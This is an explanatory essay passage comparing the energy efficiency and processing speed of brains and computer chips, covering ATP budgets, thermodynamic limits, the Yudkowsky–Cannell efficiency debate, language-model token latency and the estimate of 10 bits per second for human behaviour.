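These budgets leave out housekeeping, such as replacing proteins. When Howarth and colleagues assumed that housekeeping uses a quarter of the total, they predicted 27 micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute. Measurements in rats give 33 to 50, so the calculation accounts for most of the measured energy use.

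Levy and Calvert (2021) divide the energy by purpose instead, in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. An earlier version of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The split depends partly on whether synaptic currents count as communication or computation. The current that enters a neuron at a synapse delivers a message, but the neuron also adds it to its other inputs as part of its computation. In the 2012 budget, these currents account for half the signalling energy.

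Communication dominates energy use in chips too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2×10^-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much.

### Why so few neurons fire at once

A spike uses even more energy in a human brain than in a rat's because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses. Lennie estimates that each human spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the figure for the rat. If the cortex's average firing rate rose from his estimate of 0.16 spikes per second to 1.8, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 spikes per second, it would use more than the whole body normally does.

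Lennie's calculation still includes the squid's factor of four. Replacing it with 1.24 raises the average firing rate that the available energy can sustain to only a little over 0.2 spikes per second, because he attributes most of the energy used per spike to the synapses it activates.

Much of the energy goes on keeping neurons ready to fire. In Lennie's budget, maintaining resting voltages accounts for 38 per cent of the cortex's energy use, and the ion flows caused by spikes account for 13 per cent. This fits with a review of brain scans by Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than one at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

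Such a budget favors representing things with few spikes and few neurons. Suppose a group of neurons has to signal which one of 100 things is happening. Using a separate neuron for each thing takes 100 neurons, with one active at a time. If a different pair of neurons fires for each thing, 15 neurons are enough, because they form 105 pairs. If a resting neuron uses one unit of energy and an active neuron uses two, the first scheme uses 101 units and the second uses 17.

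Larger combinations of active neurons require fewer neurons in total but more spikes, so the best number of active neurons falls as the energy used per spike rises. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that at most about 15 per cent of the neurons in a group should be active together. Lennie, who used a higher estimate of the energy per spike in humans, got 1 to 4 per cent.

### What one bit costs

Precise signals cost more per bit than coarse ones. When a signal carries random noise, a single reading of it conveys at most

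½ × log₂(1 + S) bits,

where S is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. In a neuron, the signal is often a sum of many independent small events, such as channels opening. S then grows in proportion to the number of events, and so does the energy. Reaching S = 3 gives one bit for 3 units of energy. Getting two bits from the same reading requires S = 15, which takes 15 units, while two separate pathways with S = 3 would deliver two bits for 6.

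In 1998, Laughlin's group calculated that transmitting one bit in the blowfly's eye takes about 10,000 ATP molecules at a chemical synapse, and 1 to 10 million when a whole photoreceptor (a light-sensing cell) or the next neuron along carries it. Even the lowest figure is about 280,000 times the Landauer limit. The group concluded that dividing information among many weak pathways saves energy.

In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) extended the work to four species of fly. They showed each photoreceptor the same flickering light up to about 50 times. They took the average response as the signal and the differences between repetitions as the noise, and used both to calculate the information rate. They calculated the energy used from the cell's voltage and resistance, which determine how many ions its pumps have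 to move.

In bright light, the photoreceptors of a small fruit fly conveyed about 200 bits per second, and those of the two largest flies about 1,000. But the large flies' cells used 20 to 25 times as much energy. They used roughly 11 million ATP molecules per bit, compared with 3 million in the fruit fly. A cell needs more open channels in its membrane to respond quickly, and ions leak through these channels even in the dark.

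Within a single cell, by contrast, the energy used per bit fell as the light got brighter and the cell conveyed more information. In the large flies, it fell about tenfold. A photoreceptor uses nearly a fifth of its maximum energy just to stay ready in the dark, and a higher information rate spreads this fixed amount over more bits. Energy per bit therefore rises with the speed a cell is built for, but falls as the cell gets closer to that speed. Many slow neurons use less energy than a few fast ones only if keeping the extra neurons ready doesn't use up the energy saved.

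William Levy and Robert Baxter argued in 2002 that failures at synapses can save energy as well. A neuron responds to its inputs by firing or staying silent, which conveys at most one bit at a time, so it gains little from adding up those inputs precisely. Suppose 1,000 equally strong synapses receive a spike together. If each releases a vesicle with a probability of 0.3, the receiving neuron has to pump out the ions let in by about 300 vesicles instead of 1,000. This cuts the energy used for that pumping by 70 per cent, while the noise in the total is only about 5 per cent.

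A neuron with 300 perfectly reliable synapses would save just as much energy, but it would receive nothing from the other 700 inputs. Release failures let a neuron sample all 1,000 inputs with the same saving. They do not reduce the energy used to send a spike down the axon, which is the same whether or not the synapse releases transmitter.

*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021) tests the idea in a simulated network that learns to recognise objects in images. With random release, the network conveyed more relevant information per unit of energy. The study measured energy mainly by the average strength of the connections, a rough proxy for the current that real synapses let through.

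### Half a million times the limit, or ten

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for computing than thermodynamics requires, and suggested that its software is inefficient too. He pointed to the thousands of ions that a neuron pumps across each stretch of membrane after a spike. His ion count is right, since by the 2012 figures a spike lets in about 7,000 sodium ions per micrometre of a thin cortical axon.

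Cannell quotes the passage in his 2023 post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and rejects it. He had calculated in *Brain Efficiency* that a brain of this size runs within about an order of magnitude of the limit.

The two disagree mainly about what counts as one operation. At 10 watts and 10^14 synaptic events per second, close to the 85 trillion that Cannell's figures imply, each event costs

10 ÷ 10^14 = 10^-13 joules.

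If an event does no more than erase one bit, this is about 34 million times the Landauer limit, which is far worse than Yudkowsky's figure. Cannell counts an event as an analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision. He calculates that this needs about 100,000 charge carriers with at least 0.1 eV each:

100,000 × 0.1 × 1.6×10^-19 = 1.6×10^-15 joules.

By this standard, the brain uses only about 60 times the minimum energy. That minimum is about 540,000 times the Landauer limit, a factor that looks like waste on the first count but is treated as necessary on the second.

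| What one synaptic event counts as | Least energy (joules) | Brain's use compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3×10^-21 | 34 million times |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, erasing 16 bits | 5×10^-20 | 2 million times |
| 5-bit analogue multiplication | 2.5×10^-17 | 4,000 times |
| 8-bit analogue multiplication | 1.6×10^-15 | 60 times |

Cannell gets a factor smaller than 60 because he adds a minimum for the brain's wiring. He estimates that the synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the wiring (the axons and dendrites) needs about the same. The total minimum is 0.2 to 2 watts, so the brain's 10 watts is 5 to 50 times the minimum.

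The brain's actual energy use is much less uncertain than the minimum. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, divided the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses and got 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. At one event every two seconds, that is 3 to 5×10^-14 joules per event, which is within a factor of about three of the estimate above. In Attwell and Laughlin's budget, a single vesicle takes 1.4×10^-14 joules, not counting the spike that triggers it.

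The brain can appear to use as little energy as physics allows if we count small enough events as operations. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts each tunnelling of a proton inside an ion channel as a logical operation, and arrives at 1.2×10^21 operations per second in the cortex, which would take 3.6 watts at the Landauer limit. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports another theoretical estimate, of 1.26 times the limit. To use either figure as a measure of the brain's efficiency, we would need evidence that the brain actually computes with all those microscopic events. Sending a spike with fewer channels would not improve efficiency as measured by the proton count, because the number of operations would fall too.

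### Testing the assumptions

Cannell's figure depends heavily on 8-bit precision. In an analogue device, each extra bit takes about four times as many carriers, so 5 bits need only a sixty-fourth as many as 8 bits. The spine measurements by Bartol, Samavat and their colleagues suggest 4 to 5 bits for the strength of a synapse, and a single noisy transmission conveys much less than that. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses have less than 8-bit precision, but replies that the most precise ones dominate the average because the energy needed rises so steeply with precision. That argument holds only if a sizeable fraction of synapses reach 8 bits.

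The 100,000 or so ions that cross the membrane in a typical transmission match his calculation, but they also serve to change the voltage of a large cell. The time constant and resistance that Mainen and Sejnowski measured in rat neurons imply a capacitance of 134 picofarads. In such a cell, 100,000 ions raise the voltage by about 0.12 millivolts, and reaching the threshold may take a rise of 20 millivolts. A synapse would need to let in about this many ions even if each event conveyed only one bit, so the match is weak evidence for 8-bit multiplication.

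*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that nothing in physics requires a multiplication to be analogue, and that a digital one could use as little as 0.32 eV, roughly the energy needed to erase both 8-bit inputs. Cannell replies that this ignores how real multipliers work and the wires they need. Existing chips do use far more energy than the erasure limit. The 20 femtojoules for a 32-bit addition are about 200,000 times the energy needed to erase 32 bits, so by this standard chips are about as inefficient as Yudkowsky thinks the brain is.

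The 0.1 eV per carrier comes from the need for reliability. A device that tells 0 from 1 by an energy barrier E makes errors with a probability of about

e^(−E ÷ kT).

A device with an energy barrier of exactly kT ln 2 would be wrong half the time. At body temperature, it makes an error about once in 40 operations with a barrier of 0.1 eV, and about once in 10^16 with a barrier of 1 eV. Cannell assumes that the device loses the whole barrier energy at every operation. According to the reply, however, a circuit could in principle recover most of that energy, so even a very reliable erasure need dissipate only kT ln 2. In the comments, Cannell answers that ordinary computers and brains recover none of it, and agrees that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

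Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiny devices, each about a nanometre long, that must each use 0.1 to 1 eV to pass on a bit. This predicts about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, close to the figure for real chips. The wire's capacitance explains the match more simply. At 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, a millimetre of wire charged to 1 volt stores 100 femtojoules, and an ordinary circuit turns that energy into heat.

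The two explanations differ at lower voltages. At 0.1 volts, Cannell's model predicts about 10 femtojoules, whereas the wire would store only 1 femtojoule. Thermal noise on such a wire is about 0.14 millivolts, so a 100-millivolt signal would still be roughly 700 times larger. The receiving transistor needs more than 100 millivolts to switch quickly and cleanly, but this is a limit of transistors. Cannell's figure therefore describes present wiring well but is not a physical minimum.

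Sending a spike along a millimetre of 0.3-micrometre axon takes about 200 femtojoules, the same as switching a millimetre of present-day chip wire on and off again at 1 volt.

Both could in principle do much better by signalling reversibly. If a circuit raises the voltage on a wire gradually, over a time t much longer than the product of the wire's resistance R and capacitance C, the heat it produces is only about

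C × V² × (R × C ÷ t),

and the circuit can take back the rest of the energy when it lowers the voltage. Halving the speed halves the heat. For the millimetre of copper wire in this example, R × C is 0.2 nanoseconds. Charging it to 1 volt over a whole millisecond, about the length of a spike, would waste just 4×10^-20 joules, or 13 times the Landauer limit. A machine as slow as the brain could in theory signal millions of times more cheaply than the brain does.

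Nobody has built a large computer that works this way. The circuits that raise the voltage and recover the energy also lose some, and transistors leak more the longer each step lasts. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that reversible machines have to be much larger or slower because they must avoid erasing bits. He also considers light too bulky for short connections, since its wavelength is about 1,000 times an electron's, and superconducting wires impractical. The reply points out that some superconductors already work at liquid-nitrogen temperature.

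Yudkowsky's half a million is therefore reasonable as a claim about what physics allows, and may even be too low. Cannell argues that Yudkowsky must have meant ordinary computers, because he blamed pumping ions and never mentioned reversible computing. The brain does much better on that reading, but reducing the figure to ten would still require synapses to be more precise than anyone has measured them to be.

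### A large slow memory or a small fast one

Cannell uses the energy argument to defend the brain's slowness. If a machine reads N stored values at every step, takes f steps per second and spends energy E on each value, its power is

P = N × f × E.

At 10 watts and 10^-13 joules per value, N × f can be at most 10^14. The machine could then read any of these:

- 10^14 values once per second
- 10^11 values 1,000 times per second
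- 100,000 values a billion times per second

Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for anything that learns, because a learner has to store its experience. At 5 bits each, 170 trillion synapses could hold about 390,000 bits for every second of a 70-year life. He estimates that the brain's storage roughly matches the compressed information arriving through the senses over a lifetime, and doubts that the match is a coincidence.

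The brain also saves energy by storing each connection strength in the synapse that uses it. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip that had to fetch 10^15 bits of connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away would spend 3,000 joules on each pass through a brain-sized network, or 300 kilowatts at 100 passes per second. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which is about 10,000 times less data.

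The trade-off is less strict than the equation suggests. A machine does not have to read its whole memory at every step, and a chip can fetch a connection strength once and use it for many copies of the network. Cannell notes that the 1,000 graphics chips needed to hold a brain-sized network in 2021 could run 1,000 copies of it in parallel. Sharing each fetch among the copies would cut the 300 kilowatts to 300 watts per copy.

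A more basic objection is that machines can use more than 10 watts. A brain is limited by the energy its owner gets from food and by the size of the birth canal. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, one reader suggests that an AI could build a brain the size of a factory. Others discuss a comparison with flight, where birds may use less energy per mile than jets, but jets are faster and carry passengers. According to one commenter's summary, Cannell accepts that energy will not tightly constrain the first human-level AI, though he expects it to become a larger share of the cost.

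Cannell calculates that a machine as efficient as the brain would need 10 watts to run at the brain's top rate of 1,000 steps per second, and 10 kilowatts to run at a million. Ten kilowatts is what a few electric ovens use. The faster machine would draw a thousand times as much power but use the same amount of energy for each thought.

At a billion steps per second, the power reaches 10 megawatts. A power station could easily supply that, but Cannell calculates that a brain-sized machine using that much power would become hotter than the surface of the sun. Spreading the machine out would make it possible to cool, but its signals would have to travel further.

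## Why faster parts do not give equally faster thought

People take about half a second to name an object in a picture. A language model takes several milliseconds to write one word, on a chip that runs through more than two million clock cycles per millisecond. In both cases, the time taken depends on how fast the parts are, how many steps must happen one after another, and how long each step waits for data.

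### Recognising a scene in 150 milliseconds

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, measured how quickly people can make sense of a photograph. They flashed each picture for 20 milliseconds and asked viewers to respond only if it contained an animal. The viewers had never seen the pictures before. Because reaction times include the time needed to move, the researchers also recorded electrical signals from the brain.

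About 150 milliseconds after the flash, the signals over the front of the head began to differ between pictures with and without animals, so the viewers' brains must have told the two apart by then. Responding takes longer, and even the fastest responses in such tasks come after about 250 milliseconds.

Practice does not shorten the 150 milliseconds the brain takes to categorise a picture. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks. The participants then categorised new pictures as fast as the familiar ones, which suggests that a fixed series of processing stages takes up the time.

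According to the vision researcher VanRullen, neurons in monkeys that respond to particular objects do so within about 100 milliseconds. He adds that this early recognition does not directly lead to conscious perception, so 150 milliseconds is not the time a conscious thought takes.

In 150 milliseconds, neurons can carry out 15 steps in sequence if each step takes 10 milliseconds, or 30 if each takes 5. Some of these steps happen in the eye, before the signal reaches the brain.

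### The hundred-step argument

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had already made this kind of calculation into a general argument in 1982, in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each step, and people do many difficult things in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must do them in about a hundred steps. *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, which Feldman later co-wrote, gives the examples of naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun. People do both in about half a second, while the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks.

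Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used the rule to reject the idea that the brain works like a conventional computer, which looks up instructions and carries them out one after another. Such a machine built from neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

The rule limits serial depth, not the total amount of work. At 85 trillion synaptic events per second, half a second contains about 42 trillion events, or more than 400 billion for each of the hundred steps. Longer tasks can also have many more steps, with room for 6,000 steps of 10 milliseconds each in a minute of thought. Under the rule, everything a neuron does between receiving its inputs and firing counts as a single step, however complicated it is.

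Language models have a similar serial depth. A large one might have about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications in sequence, or about 200 per token. Each one multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and adds up the products. If each sum has 12,000 terms, multiplying and then adding in pairs, as in the rough imitation of a neuron, takes 15 rounds, or 60 clock steps. All 200 matrix multiplications would then take 12,000 clock steps, or 5 microseconds at 2.4 GHz. Real models usually take about a thousand times longer per token.

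### Why one token takes milliseconds

Most of this delay comes from memory. A model has to finish one token before starting the next, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip needs all the weights that the model uses for that token. Some models use only a fraction of their weights each time. DeepSeek's V3.1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion.

The weights of a large model do not fit on the processor, so they sit in memory chips beside it. Memory bandwidth is the amount of stored data that the processor can read per second, and it sets a minimum time for each token:

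time per token ≥ size of the active weights ÷ memory bandwidth.

AMD lists a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second for its MI355X accelerator. For a model with 100 gigabytes of active weights, that gives

100 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 12.5 ms,

or 80 tokens per second. At its peak clock rate of 2.4 GHz, the chip goes through 30 million clock steps in that time.

The arithmetic takes far less time. If each weight takes one byte, 100 gigabytes holds 100 billion weights, and multiplying and adding each one takes 200 billion operations. AMD lists about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for the chip, so the arithmetic would take 0.04 milliseconds. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and doubling the clock rate would barely help.

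More bandwidth helps a great deal. Nvidia lists up to 22 terabytes per second for its newer Rubin processor, which would cut the time to 4.5 milliseconds and raise the rate to 220 tokens per second. Actual rates on a single chip are lower, because chips don't reach their full listed bandwidth and must also read the values stored for earlier text.

### Many chips, many users and weights on the chip

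Several chips can divide the weights among themselves and read them at the same time. Eight MI355X chips could read 100 gigabytes in 1.6 milliseconds. But each chip then has only part of every result, so the chips must exchange their parts before the next multiplication can begin. If each exchange takes 5 microseconds and a token needs 200 of them, the exchanges add 1 millisecond per token. Eight chips would then take about 2.6 milliseconds per token and 64 chips about 1.2, so eight times as many chips would only roughly double the speed.

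Serving many users together, called batching, raises throughput without making any one answer faster. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. With 100 users, a single MI355X could in principle generate 8,000 tokens per second, but each user would still get 80. Throughput grows with the number of users until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, at about 300 users in this example.

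Another method, speculative decoding, shortens the chain. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If three predictions in a row are right, the hardware has read the large model's weights once instead of three times.

Some companies avoid most of the reading by keeping the weights on the processor. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its arithmetic units. The company lists a memory bandwidth of 21 million gigabytes per second, enough to read the whole memory in about 2 microseconds. The start-up Taalas goes further and builds the weights of one model into the chip's circuits.

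The table compares such systems with a presenter who speaks 160 words per minute, or about 3.6 tokens per second if a token is three quarters of a word. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the Nvidia and Cerebras rates in 2025, and Taalas reported its own rate in 2026.

| System and model | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MI355X, 100 GB of active weights (calculated) | 80 | 12.5 ms | 22 times |
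| Eight Nvidia Blackwell chips, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,038 | 0.96 ms | 290 times |
| Cerebras, Llama 4 Maverick | 2,522 | 0.40 ms | 710 times |
| Taalas, Llama 3.1 8B | about 17,000 | 0.06 ms | 4,800 times |

The fastest rates come from small models. Maverick uses 17 billion weights per token, and the Taalas chip runs a model with only 8 billion, which is much less capable than the leading models. Reading memory also isn't the only cause of delay. The Cerebras processor could read its entire memory about 200 times in the 0.4 milliseconds it takes to write a token, so most of that time must go to other things, such as moving results around and waiting for earlier layers to finish.

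### The dispute over clock speed

Ege Erdil used delays like these to argue against the usual comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He took the example of Nvidia's A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times per second. Reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other overheads, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. If each token requires 200 of these in sequence, it takes 20 milliseconds, so the chip produces 50 tokens per second.

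Erdil considered this not far from human reading speed and concluded that current models do not think meaningfully faster than people. He preferred to compare throughput. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. A language model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, so a computer matching the brain's rate could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

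He was right that a clock step is not a step of thought, but his 20 milliseconds is the time needed to use the chip efficiently, not the shortest possible time. Two hundred of the smallest multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. In 2025, Artificial Analysis measured rates 20 to 50 times higher than his 50 tokens per second. Throughput is also a poor measure of speed for work that must be done in order, such as a proof in which each line depends on the one before.

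An engineer who works on AI chips replied under the post that the delays come from sharing hardware. Nvidia's H100 has about 560,000 units that multiply and add, so each unit has to process many of a model's billions of weights in turn. A machine with a separate unit for each of 175 billion weights would not have to fetch them. The engineer estimated that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain and need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100.

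Erdil objected that a machine with 10^15 such units would cover about 2 square kilometres, so even light would take several microseconds to cross it. The engineer answered that its regions would not have to share one clock. But as Erdil pointed out, signals would still have to travel between the regions, which would delay each token just as much.

In the smaller machine, arithmetic would take longer than moving signals. The silicon would cover about 250 square metres, or 2.5 for each of 100 layers. A signal in optical fibre crosses the 1.6-metre width of a layer in 8 nanoseconds, so crossing all the layers takes 0.8 microseconds. The 200 multiplications, at 60 clock steps each, take about 7 microseconds at the H100's clock rate. Together, these times allow about 130,000 tokens per second, which is 37,000 times the speed of speech but well short of a million. The engineer allowed only about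 10 clock steps per layer, which is too few to add up thousands of products.

The dispute resumed in 2025 over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which allows a thousand transistor operations per spike. Some critics called a thousand far too low, since one neuron has thousands of synapses and a single multiplication involves thousands of transistors. Defenders replied, correctly, that the thousand counts only steps in sequence, and that most of the transistors in a multiplication switch at the same time. If a multiplication takes about 8 clock steps, a thousand clock steps are enough for 125 multiplications in sequence.

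An H100 could work out a single round of spikes among 7,000 neurons that all connect to each other in about 29 microseconds, roughly 340 times faster than a neural step of 10 milliseconds. The chip would spend most of that time reading the 49 million connection weights, at 16 bits each and its listed 3.35 terabytes per second. One critic calculated that the round would take about a millisecond, or a million clock steps, but that calculation multiplies one table of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers by another. A round of spikes only requires multiplying the table by a list of 7,000 numbers, which takes 7,000 times fewer operations.

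The objection about memory is much stronger for a network as large as a brain. At 5 bits each, 170 trillion synaptic strengths take up about 106 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 370 MI355X chips. Each chip holds 288 gigabytes and takes 36 milliseconds to read all of it, so a machine that read every strength at every step would be more than three times slower than the brain.

Ten times as many chips would cut the reading time to 3.6 milliseconds. The machine could also skip synapses that have not received a spike. At one spike per synapse every two seconds, only about 0.5 per cent of synapses are active in any 10 milliseconds. However, chips read memory fastest in long unbroken runs, so reading scattered values would lose much of the gain.

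AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* also compares brains and computers by how fast they move information. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of links a computer can follow each second in a huge random network. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows 18 to 640 trillion per second. The best supercomputer in 2014 reached 23 trillion, and in November 2025 Nvidia reported 410 trillion on a cluster of 8,192 H100s. By this measure, a large cluster now roughly equals one brain, although its transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

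Other defenders treat clock rate as a sign of how fast silicon could run. They estimate that chips can handle about 10,000 times as much power per unit of volume as brain tissue, and conclude that any algorithm that runs in a brain could run much faster on a chip. At least one critic withdrew his objection after reading this argument. But designers have mostly used extra power to run more units rather than faster ones. Clock rate is good evidence that much faster thought is physically possible, but weak evidence of how fast a machine built to serve many users cheaply will be.

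### From faster thinking to faster work

Faster thinking speeds up a job only as far as the rest of the job allows. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

Suppose a chemist spends 90 per cent of a project thinking and 10 per cent waiting for reactions to finish. Thinking 30 times faster would make the project 7.7 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would make it only 10 times faster.

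Response time also depends on how much reasoning a machine has to do. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A problem that needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than four minutes at 80 tokens per second, or about 8 seconds at 2,522.

Forecasts of AI progress often assume speed-ups much smaller than a million. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what would happen if AI took over all the research at an AI company. They define this scenario as one in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each system thinks 30 times faster than a human. If human thought runs at the speed of speech, that 30-fold speed-up corresponds to about 107 tokens per second.

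Thirty systems at 30 times human speed do 900 times as much thinking as the person they replace. Yet Davidson and Houlden estimate that software would at first improve only 2 to 32 times faster than it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The gain is smaller because research also needs computing power for experiments, which Davidson and Houlden hold fixed, and because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

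In a later scenario, their AI systems think 120 times faster than people. This relies on Ryan Greenblatt's guess about what would follow from a million-fold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently software uses it. He suggests the increase might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each much more capable but only four times faster.

### Ten bits per second

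Human output looks even slower when measured in bits. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. They used results from earlier studies and competitions rather than new experiments, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

The information a person produces in a task can be measured by counting the different correct actions they could have taken in the available time, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as how hard a typist hits a key. The base-2 logarithm of that count is the number of bits. A fast typist copies 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the letters are random.

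In memory contests, taking in information can be timed separately from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Another champion memorised a shuffled deck of cards, which has about 2^226 possible orders, in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorising random binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

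Zheng and Meister's examples range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, partly because the counting methods differ. The examples include 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The higher figure comes from a study based on how predictable each syllable was from the one before. The estimate of 1 bit per character also allows for longer context, which makes the text more predictable and lowers the count. Ten bits per second is therefore only a rough figure.

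Zheng and Meister contrast the information rate of human behaviour with the flow of information into the eye. A single cone, a light-sensing cell for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. That is over 100 million times the rate of behaviour, and they suggest this ratio may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

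They also write that a single cortical neuron conveys about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does. That estimate assumes the neuron fires several spikes per second, each carrying about 2 bits. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, the rate drops to about 0.3 bits per second.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, he found the argument convincing. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, puts a number on the objection. Describing the positions of 14 groups of joints, with 10 possible positions each, 10 times per second takes

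14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This estimate is too high because it ignores how predictable movement is, just as counting the keys on a keyboard overestimates the information in typing. A knee's position is easy to predict from where it was a tenth of a second earlier and from what the hip is doing. Even so, a person who talks while walking over rough ground probably controls more than 10 bits per second of movement.

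Zheng and Meister also respond to the objection that people seem to see a whole scene in sharp detail. They argue that this impression is an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. They doubt reports of photographic memory too. In a case from 1970, a person seemed to memorise images of 10,000 random dots in two minutes each, which would require taking in about 83 bits per second, but no later study has supported the report.

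Some critics suggest that the brain learns a great deal from its senses unconsciously. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens learned that lines fell within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is only about 2 bits of information, or log₂(180 ÷ 40). This figure measures what the kittens learned about their surroundings, but not how much processing they needed to learn it.

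The same gap between output and processing means we can't treat 10 bits per second as a limit of the brain's hardware. In Thorpe and colleagues' experiment, each decision about whether a photograph contained an animal conveyed at most one bit. One bit in 150 milliseconds is less than 7 bits per second, but the visual system had to process the whole picture to make that decision.

A language model does far more work per bit of output. If a token is about four characters of English, it carries about 4 bits by the method used for the typist. To produce it, a model with 100 gigabytes of active weights reads 800 billion bits, or 200 billion for every bit of output. This ratio differs from the one for the eye because it counts stored weights rather than sensory input. Still, the model's few bits of output are not evidence that its chip has slow transistors.

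People may also have had little use for a higher rate. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, Zheng and Meister say we need 10 bits per second only in the worst situations, because our surroundings usually change much more slowly.

Neurons working in parallel can carry information much faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that the million axons leaving each eye can transmit up to about 100 million bits per second. These axons use ordinary spikes, so the rate of 10 bits per second must depend on how the brain selects and uses information, as well as on how fast its neurons work.

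## Which algorithms slow and noisy parts allow

A brain's slow parts rule out some methods and make the others take longer. A method with 1,000 sequential steps takes 10 seconds at 10 milliseconds per step, but only a microsecond on a chip that does one step per tick of a 1 GHz clock. An animal that has to react within 200 milliseconds has time for about 20 neural steps, so it can't use this method, however simple each step is.

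### Depth against total work

A brain can often avoid a long chain of steps by doing more work at once. Searching a sorted list of a million names by repeatedly halving it takes about 20 looks in sequence, or 200 milliseconds at 10 milliseconds per look. If a million neurons each stored one name and all compared it with the target at the same time, they would find the match in a single 10-millisecond step, but they would make 50,000 times as many comparisons.

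Some tasks can be done in fewer sequential steps without extra operations. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, as many as adding them one after another, but only 10 rounds of simultaneous additions.

The best algorithm depends on the hardware. With billions of slow parts working in parallel, it makes sense to do a lot of extra work to save a few sequential steps, while with a few fast parts it is usually better to take more steps and do less work in total.

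### A table or a program

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* illustrates this trade-off with the sine function. To calculate sin(x) in two clock cycles, an engineer would have to store a giant table of answers. With 10 cycles, the engineer could first subtract whole turns of the circle from x and use a much smaller table. With 200 cycles, a short program could calculate the answer without a table.

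Suppose a table must give the sine of any x from 0 to 1,000 radians to within one millionth. The sine never changes faster than x, so entries can be 2 millionths of a radian apart, and the table needs 500 million of them. Because the sine repeats every 2π, subtracting whole turns first cuts this to 3.1 million. Drawing a straight line between neighbouring entries, a distance h apart, gives an error of at most h² ÷ 8, so a spacing of 0.0028 is enough and the table needs only about 2,200 entries.

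The program uses the series

sin(x) = x − x³ ÷ 6 + x⁵ ÷ 120 − …

The first six terms of the Taylor series for sine are accurate to within one ten-millionth for angles up to a quarter turn, and the values for all other angles follow from the symmetry of the sine curve.

| Method | Steps in sequence (approximate) | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Look up x directly | 1 | 500 million |
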